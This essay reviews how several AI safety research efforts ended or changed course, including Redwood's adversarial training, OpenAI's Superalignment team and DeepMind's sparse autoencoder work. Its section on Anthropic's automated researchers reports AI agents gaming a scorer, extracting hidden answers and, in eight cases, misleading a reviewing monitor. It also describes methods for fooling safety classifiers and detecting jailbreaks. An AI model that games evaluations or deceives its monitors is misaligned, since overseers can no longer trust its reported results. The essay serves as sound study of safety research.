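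Ziegler and colleagues also changed some figures. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the tool had made attacks ten times faster in an informal experiment, but later timings showed a speedup of less than twofold. In the original abstract, they highlighted a fall in unsafe sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%. They correctly attributed this to the classifier before adversarial training, but a hasty reader could easily have credited adversarial training itself. In the final abstract, they replaced these percentages with the times from the second table.

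Redwood Research offered three explanations for the weak results, which it labelled "informed speculation".

The most damaging problem concerned the doubled attack times, the project's main positive result. Contractors had often found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks made with the tool. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise signs of these attacks. That would make contractors take longer to fool it even if it had become no better at recognising injuries. Retraining after many small batches would have forced contractors to keep finding new weaknesses.

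Redwood had also given contractors the wrong goal. It told them to get the score as low as possible with a sentence that still involved an injury, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character says somebody "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which hints at an earlier throat-slitting. The classifier was therefore trained on few blatant injuries, which may be why some still got through. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for the most obvious injury they could get past the filter.

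The last explanation was that the task let a classifier fail just because it didn't understand the story. A larger model would understand more and fail less, but this would teach researchers little about alignment, where the main worry is a system that knows what it is doing. Redwood suggested counting only vivid descriptions of injury, and training the story-writing model itself to avoid them. A model too weak to write such a description could hardly fail, and any model that did fail would presumably know enough about injuries to learn to avoid describing them.

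These explanations are more useful to an outsider than the three possible causes MIRI gave in 2020, because each comes with a change that another team could try. But Redwood had not tried those changes on this task, so the explanations remain guesses by the people who knew the project best.

Redwood thought its own choices might explain the result, so it did not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails. It concluded only that nobody should expect robustness to come easily in a hard setting "while making lots of mistakes". It still considered the method one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophes. That reading of the evidence is fair but also convenient, because a team can blame almost any disappointing experiment on how it was run. A second attempt with the listed mistakes fixed would have been a much better test.

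### Correcting a claim and stopping the work

Under the Committee on Publication Ethics' guidelines, a journal would probably have issued at most a correction to this paper. The misses and the later timings were still valid. Redwood corrected only the impression that these results were a large step towards reliable AI.

Redwood also explained its separate decision to stop work on the injury filter. It wanted to study adversarial training on simple tasks that a computer could check, because waiting for human contractors made every experiment slow. When a reader asked why the team wouldn't fix the problems it had identified, Redwood replied that this would mean more or less starting again. The new experiments were meant to test some of the same guesses, including those about whether training on the worst failures matters and how often a model needs updating.

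In September 2022 Redwood retracted a claim and ended one project, but said it was continuing the agenda. The agenda ended less visibly. By March 2023, outside critics understood that Redwood had largely cancelled its work on adversarial training. Arb Research's 2025 review lists Redwood under "control", research on how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to bypass their safeguards.

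Redwood's account can't explain this later change, because Ziegler wrote it while the team still planned to continue. A student who found only that post would learn a lot about what went wrong with the filter, but would also think Redwood was enthusiastic about adversarial training.

### Who used the account?

The team released its data and trained model as well as the explanation, which gave outsiders plenty of material to examine. The earliest visible use was in the comments on dmz's post, where Quintin Pope gave GPT-3 the story about the exploding eyes and found that it noticed the injury if told to go through the text step by step. A member of the team replied that this was expected, because Thomas had designed the example to fool a different model, and that the test should be how easily someone could find a failure in a given model by attacking that model. Pope could run his test only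 because Redwood had published the example in full.

Later posts that link to Redwood Research's account include a chapter on adversarial training in an introductory AI safety course, an essay on the vulnerability of machine learning systems, and a March 2023 critique of Redwood. The critique pointed out that the organisation had changed its research agenda several times. Publishing mistakes makes critics' work easier, but a link doesn't show how much these critics relied on the account.

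One LessWrong reader later judged the team much more kindly, praising it for not always presenting its research in a positive light. The reader also thought it had made no similar errors since. This is only one person's opinion, but researchers have systematically studied how colleagues treat scientists who correct themselves.

The academic paper *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) also cites the project. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity directly, so researchers don't have to find a sentence that fools the model. The Redwood team had recommended work in this direction but credited the idea to a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, so the citation is poor evidence that Redwood influenced anyone's choice of method. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) cite the Redwood paper in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*.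 They tried to prevent one narrowly defined kind of harmful answer, and every defence they tested, including their own, failed in some circumstances. This fits Redwood's warning that robustness is hard to achieve.

In the final paper, Ziegler and colleagues still present the doubled attack times as increased robustness. The suspicion that much of this gain was illusory appears in the forum post, so a researcher who follows a citation to the paper could easily miss the most important part of the correction.

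Adversarial training remained in use without Redwood. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as the basic defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The document adds that the method is "not a silver bullet" on its own and that the field has developed more advanced defences. Redwood was therefore right that the method had a future, but the method is still far from the near-perfect reliability Redwood had hoped for.

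### A post-mortem without a research result

*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, which Kabir Kumar posted on LessWrong in December 2025, is as candid as Redwood's account but doesn't show whether a research idea works. Kumar runs AI Plans, an organisation that hosts online alignment events, and had organised the Moonshot Alignment Program, a part-time research sprint planned for 2 August to 6 September 2025.

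In *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, Kumar had invited people to form small teams and look for a method of giving an AI system the right values, along with strong evidence that the method would still work for superintelligence. Participants would work at least ten hours a week, and the programme would end with a public poster session and a job fair. The 298 people who signed up included senior engineers from Nvidia and Meta, and about half of the applicants had PhDs. The programme started two weeks late, and only about 15 people took part.

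Kumar blamed the late start and named its causes. He had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, expecting colleagues to write most of it, but he turned out to be the only person with the necessary technical knowledge, communication skills and several free hours a day. A colleague built software to help rank the applicants. Kumar had doubts about it but did not want to discourage someone who was working for free, and he lost several days fixing it before finding that it was faster to rank them by hand. The guides to each research area also took far longer than he expected, because they required a lot of reading and mathematics.

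Next time, he planned to promise feedback to only 50 people, announce the programme at least three months ahead and start with a simple reading list.

His explanation for the low turnout is less certain. Signing up was free, but applicants had to pass a timed test and join a team before starting, so many might have dropped out even if the programme had begun on time. Kumar did not report how many people left at each stage, which would have helped separate the effect of the delay from ordinary loss of interest. The post also contains no evidence about the approaches the teams were supposed to test. If another organiser ran the programme well and it produced nothing, that would be a different and probably more informative kind of failure.

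Readers were friendly. One argued that Kumar should have started on time and either dropped the feedback, which was not essential, or sent it a month after the programme. The same reader thought that failing "ambitiously and visibly" was valuable because it puts people in touch with others who can help, warns them about mistakes to avoid and makes them less afraid of embarrassment. Kumar replied that he had already met several researchers through the programme and that some had joined his team. When another reader asked what he meant by engaging with the "actual problem" of alignment, he said he was writing a post about it. Neither reader asked when the other 280 or so applicants had dropped out.

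## OpenAI's Superalignment team: a programme ended by dissolving its team

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team had about 25 members, and OpenAI had publicly promised it computing power. As with Kumar's programme, which attracted too few people to test its ideas, the ending left it unclear whether the team's ideas worked.

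### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. Their *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) started from the same problem as amplification and debate, which is that people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are.

They did not plan to solve this for superintelligence directly. Their goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. They would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step. A human-level researcher should be easier to supervise than a superintelligence, but it has to be trustworthy, because its mistakes could carry over into every system it helps to align. The plan for the first automated researcher therefore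 had three parts:

1. Train it, using AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, and study how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
2. Check it, by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Test the checks, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods catch them.

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that time. It called the new team its chief research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it wasn't clear how much of the 20% was for the new team.

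In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that they had solved it. Unlike most research agendas, theirs also included a goal in case of failure. If they could not become very confident in their solutions, they hoped their findings would at least let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately".

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

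The team's main published experiment was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023). No superhuman AI system existed, so nobody could test how people would supervise one. The experiment therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

The researchers first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels. If the student simply copied its supervisor, it would perform no better. But a large model may already have learned a lot about the task from its earlier training, so it might infer the intended task from the labels and ignore the errors.

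To measure this, the researchers also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has covered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%.

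| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the gap between the models was small | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
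| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues found encouraging because there was no obvious reason to expect this. However, results were worst on the last task, predicting people's preferences, which is the closest to real alignment work because developers use models that do this to train chatbots. A weakly supervised preference model recovered little of what the large model could do. No single fix worked on all three tasks.

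The experiments also showed that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily learn to predict what a human reviewer would say instead of what is true. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models. Second, GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from.

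The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. They expected to need a closer analogy to the real problem, methods that work at larger scales, and an understanding of when and why those methods work before they could claim a solution. Among other things, they suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models to see if the results looked similar. They also released code, so other groups could continue the work without them.

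### May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week. Sutskever gave no research-related reason for leaving. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally.

Leike was much more critical. According to CNN (2024), he posted on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

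A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work all said the team had never received anything close to the pledged 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said the shortage had ruled out the team's more ambitious ideas.

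One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping a pledge that allows this reading.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortages of computing power began. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped directing the team, which lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If so, the boardroom dispute can't fully explain them.

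OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. It had already told Bloomberg News that, instead of keeping a separate team, it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a long post. They thanked him, said there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI safely, and promised to continue "safety research targeting different timescales", according to the text reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024).

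### No verdict on the research

The dissolution was therefore announced and explained, but the explanations concerned priorities, resources and how to organise a company. Leike did not say that the plan had run into a technical obstacle. Altman and Brockman did not say whether they still thought an automated alignment researcher was a good goal, or whether weak-to-strong training had taught them anything. By the standard in the team's footnote, this was the time to tell the community what the team had found and how to plan.

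Former members could not easily fill the gap. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had been unaware of the clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. By then Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu, three of the weak-to-strong paper's main authors, had also left.

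A shortage of computing power can also make it hard to tell what leaders think of the research. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the plan but wanted the chips for products, or they may have refused the chips because they privately doubted it. Kahn took their reply to Leike to mean that they now preferred testing models in development to working out theoretical approaches for future ones. That might be a mild criticism of the team, but it would be odd to criticise the weak-to-strong experiments this way, since they tested existing models.

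Either explanation fits, so the end of the team is very weak evidence about whether its idea was sound. It is better evidence of how far a safety team can rely on a company's promise of resources. Someone choosing a research topic in June 2024 would have learned more from the table of results above than from anything OpenAI published about the dissolution.

### "Not just the name but the team, correct?"

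Even people who follow the field closely disagreed about what had ended. In December 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed "the name" of the Superalignment team among things known to be inactive. A reader asked in the comments whether the team was gone too, and one of the survey's authors replied that the work was continuing under a different name, with a different but overlapping group of people.

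The reader was not convinced. They understood from press coverage that OpenAI had dissolved the team completely and that its central figures had left. They also hadn't seen any new work from OpenAI towards the team's stated goal, an automated alignment researcher. The survey author then made a weaker claim. OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work, but the main point was that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. The reader accepted this at once.

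The reader had the better evidence about OpenAI itself. The survey's entry for Alignment Science describes using reasoning models to prevent unsafe outputs, and lists two publications, a safety report on the o1-preview model and a paper on deliberative alignment. This is alignment work, but mainly about making current models behave well. The team had also just lost its head, John Schulman. A larger group, Safety Systems, had about 80 people, many of whom worked on problems such as offensive language and copyright. There was some continuity, since Burns and colleagues had thanked Boaz Barak and Mia Glaese of Alignment Science. But the survey used only public information, so OpenAI could have been working on automated researchers without outsiders knowing.

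The author's second claim has held up well. People with no connection to the original team soon began studying weak-to-strong training. For example, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how far a student can improve on its supervisor. It shows that the supervisor has to be fairly good already, and that too much training on its labels makes the student learn the supervisor's errors. The second result gives a theoretical basis for what Burns and colleagues had seen in their experiments.

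### Automated researchers at Anthropic

The agenda's main goal moved to Anthropic, along with some of the team's members. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) described AI agents doing research on the weak-to-strong problem. Leike and Kirchner were co-authors.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, the kind of task on which the 2023 results were worst. Their best PGR was 23%. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached a PGR of 97%, and the work cost about $18,000.

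That number overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They also worked out some of the hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

A fairer test is whether the ideas work elsewhere. The best one also worked on maths and coding problems, while another worked on maths but not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, and named other methods they had not tried.

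Wen and colleagues also pointed out that scientists usually publish only what worked, whereas automated researchers record every dead end by default. If companies released these logs, the next team could search them for failed approaches before trying the same ones. The logs would serve some of the purpose of a post-mortem without anyone having to write one.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents a wider range of problems, ten known faults in language models that included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

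In each round, an agent read about earlier attempts and wrote a short paper describing its new method before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an independent program scored it on several benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

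The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

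The last experiment was closest to the 2023 plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. However, it searched for whatever scored well on the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten faults. The two models were also almost equally capable, so the gap between them was far smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

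Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a step that broke the rules. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. The researchers warned that an agent more determined to score well could be harder to catch.

These results show that the idea of an automated alignment researcher was still worth pursuing after OpenAI dissolved the team, at least for problems where a computer can score the answer. They don't show that the whole plan would have worked, because Leike and Sutskever wanted automated researchers to help align systems that people could no longer judge. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure and excluded work such as scalable oversight, where a researcher's errors could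 go unnoticed. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In *What just happened?*, the former OpenAI researcher questions whether automating alignment research is a good goal at all. The researcher argues that alignment research takes much the same skills as AI research in general, so automating it may speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. The researcher suggests that if such automation had existed a few years earlier, it might well have invented reasoning models. The August experiments do not resolve this concern. The agents' methods failed if they clearly made a model less capable, but someone could use much the same cycle of proposing, training and scoring to make models more capable by choosing different benchmarks.

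## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a decision published with its data

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team without saying what it thought of the team's research. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside AI models, stayed together and explained its change of direction. It had been working mainly on sparse autoencoders, a tool that many people hoped would make the inside of a language model readable. In March 2025 the team published an experiment in which sparse autoencoders had done badly, and said it would now give work on them a lower priority.

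### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has activations, with each concept corresponding to a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. These patterns rarely interfere with each other because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

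A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over many examples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and each z is the strength of one feature. The squared term measures the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty, scaled by λ, for using many features or using them strongly.

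Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: French (1, 0), law (0, 1) and cooking (0.6, 0.8). The activations for some word are (3, 4.2), and λ is 0.1. Here are two ways to describe these activations.

| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at 3, law at 4.2 | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cooking at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

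The cooking description is slightly inaccurate but has a lower loss, so training favours it. Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for a small Google model whose layers have 2,304 numbers, and allowed between 80 and 320 to be active at once.

To name a feature of a real autoencoder, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly and guess what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to guess. They can't look up the right answer, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a model really uses. A feature that responds to recipes might correspond to one of those concepts, or it might just be a convenient way to compress the activations.

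Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later described the original hopes as very ambitious. Autoencoders were supposed to reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent each of them cleanly, and ideally break down everything in the activations. With a complete list of a model's concepts, developers could check for deception or hidden goals even if the model behaved perfectly in tests. In a 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team also publicly released a large set of them, called Gemma Scope.

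### The test of March 2025

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, an update on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals. So they looked for a task that people cared about for its own sake and on which they could compare SAEs with well-made alternatives.

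The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The main alternative was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. An autoencoder probe works the same way but uses a few of the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations.

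The team expected the autoencoder probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily come to rely on accidental cues in its training data, such as punctuation. A probe restricted to a handful of meaningful concepts should be less likely to do this.

The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also put some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. The hardest test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new harmless tasks such as repeating the text in capital letters. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar ones for checking, and 3,850 for the hardest test.

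Each score in the table below is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much a linear probe's score fell when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Loss from using the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.001 |
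| New but similar | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.999 | 0.048 |

The linear probe was almost perfect everywhere. A probe using the best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 features fit those and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Judging by the last column, one reason may be that the autoencoder discards some of the relevant information before any probe can use it.

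Smith and colleagues worried that their evaluation was unfair because the autoencoders had not been trained on any conversations written by the model. They trained new autoencoders on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones, in several variations. All the variations helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders were useful for preparing the data, however. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and removed this and other accidental cues. Removing the cues made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

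Smith and colleagues were unsure why their prediction had failed. They offered three possible explanations and guessed that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have underperformed. The autoencoders may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. Or the dictionary may have represented accidental cues just as well as real ones, so that restricting a probe to a few features did not steer it towards the right ones. MIRI had been just as unsure in 2020 about why its secret programme failed, but DeepMind published its results, so outsiders could test the explanations themselves.

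They could not repeat the test exactly, because some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal Google dataset. But the model, the original autoencoders and most of the prompts were public, so a close copy was possible.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening, but it alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had recently reported poor results using autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer the models' behaviour. Most successes that included a proper comparison were on rather contrived tasks, such as recognising a certain kind of computer code. The team argued that any single failure was weak evidence, because the task might be unsuitable. But they also argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find useful tasks where they beat other methods.

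The team therefore gave lower priority to "fundamental" research on understanding and improving autoencoders, at least for now. It would keep using them as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. It planned to spend more time comparing models before and after extra training, and studying reasoning models and models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It said it might return to fundamental research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems.

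The team also advised researchers who wanted to continue working on autoencoders to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and more on finding out why autoencoders fail at useful tasks. It also saw value in reducing the compute needed for training. The team thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but said explicitly that it was not telling everyone to stop.

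The team ended this work only in part, explained why, and retracted nothing. The ending is unusual because the team also gave advice. A student who read the advice in April 2025 would know which problems the team considered open, what would count as progress and which simple method to beat.

The team also released unfinished work. The update described an extra penalty that suppresses features active for more than a tenth of all words, which often seem to mean nothing. One reader objected that these features might be meaningful and that the penalty had no principled justification. One of the researchers agreed that this was plausible and said they would probably have checked further "if we were continuing with SAE work", but had thought it better to release the idea than not. Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the paper *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, so the reader's doubt seems to have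 been reasonable.

### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, was grateful for the experiments but thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even if an autoencoder broke down a model's activations perfectly, a probe using a few of its features might not do better on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of human concepts. If they don't, he argued, that is a limit of interpretability in general, and he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

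Marks applied the same argument to other comparisons. In his view, when a simple method without interpretability beats an autoencoder, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method when, as here, nobody tries to understand what it has found.

Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He had also considered the other failed applications and the growing list of known faults in autoencoders. His team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. But he thought autoencoders should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a close second. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

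Arthur Conmy, another of the update's authors, said he agreed with most of what Marks had written. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work.

Marks was right about the experiment, and Smith and colleagues had already conceded that they were no longer sure even an ideal autoencoder should perform better. His point is a weaker objection to the decision, because if a linear probe does the job better, a team has less reason to work on autoencoders, whatever the explanation. It may also have less reason to work on other kinds of interpretability, which is roughly what Conmy concluded.

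A reader on LessWrong raised a different problem. The researchers had looked for a human concept inside the model, but the model might have its own, slightly different one. The reader called it "schmarmful intent" and supposed it had a 0.98 correlation with the human labels. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would score worse than a linear probe trained directly on the labels, though it might be a better guide to what the model would do next. The reader suggested testing whether autoencoders can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request. This is a good suggestion because an autoencoder would get credit for finding whatever concept the model uses.

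The two sides ended up with fairly similar views. One of the researchers compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. The researcher said autoencoders can give a useful first impression of a model's contents, but a method trained on labelled examples will probably work better once researchers know what they are looking for. Marks replied that he had always treated autoencoders this way. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds.

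In the post, DeepMind's researchers admitted that much of their recent work had disappointed them. The immediate reaction was mostly gratitude and technical argument. LessWrong's moderators promoted the post, praising it for reporting negative results and for being careful about how much those results showed.

### What other experiments found

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a similar comparison on a wide variety of datasets. Autoencoder probes did better only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when there was little data. The study also weakened the one positive result at DeepMind, because simpler methods, such as looking at the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly, could find accidental cues in a dataset about as well.

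This supports the DeepMind result but isn't fully independent of it, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda were among the five authors. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting attempts to misuse biology. Smith and colleagues thought the advantage came from combining evidence across the whole prompt, which other kinds of probe can also do.

Two other studies gave reasons to doubt that the features mean anything. Arb Research lists one of them, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, among the main critiques of the field. It concerns untrained language models, whose internal numbers are still random. Such a model has learned no concepts, so any readable features an autoencoder finds in it must come from patterns in the text or from the method itself. This makes readability weak evidence that a feature is meaningful, though features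 found in trained models may still be.

Korznikov and colleagues studied the question in two ways in February 2026. First, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and checked whether four popular autoencoder designs could recover those features. They gave each design the total number of features and the number to use at once.

When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, normally a respectable score. But they found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest. TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%.

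This is worrying for safety, because the concepts developers most want to find, such as a plan to deceive them, are presumably rare. However, the percentages don't measure how well autoencoders do on real models. The artificial features pointed in random directions and appeared independently, whereas real concepts are often related. TopK also succeeded in the simple case, so some of the failure depends on the autoencoder's design.

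In the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real language models but kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting point throughout training. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned a model's concepts, these restricted autoencoders should score much worse than fully trained ones.

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
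| How readable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small. One of the partly random versions allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, so it could still learn something. But the results suggest that researchers had been measuring progress with tests that an autoencoder can pass without finding real concepts.

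Korznikov and colleagues, who work outside DeepMind, cite its March 2025 update as one of the failures that made them doubt the features, and they propose their partly random versions of the autoencoders as a routine check for future work. They might have run the same experiments without the update, since they cite plenty of other criticism.

### Did other researchers stop?

In its survey, Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, for the year to November 2025. It estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people were working on these methods. These figures could be read as a sign that hardly anyone took DeepMind's advice.

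But many of these projects were under way before the advice appeared. Although the list has no dates, at least four of the outputs were already public by then, including the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and a set of standard tests called SAEBench. If the 44 outputs were spread evenly over the year, about 14 came out before the update. If each also took six months, about 36 had begun before it. These are guesses, but they show that we can't learn much from the total about whether the update changed anyone's plans. Researchers in other fields have had much better data for studying how rivals react to published failures.

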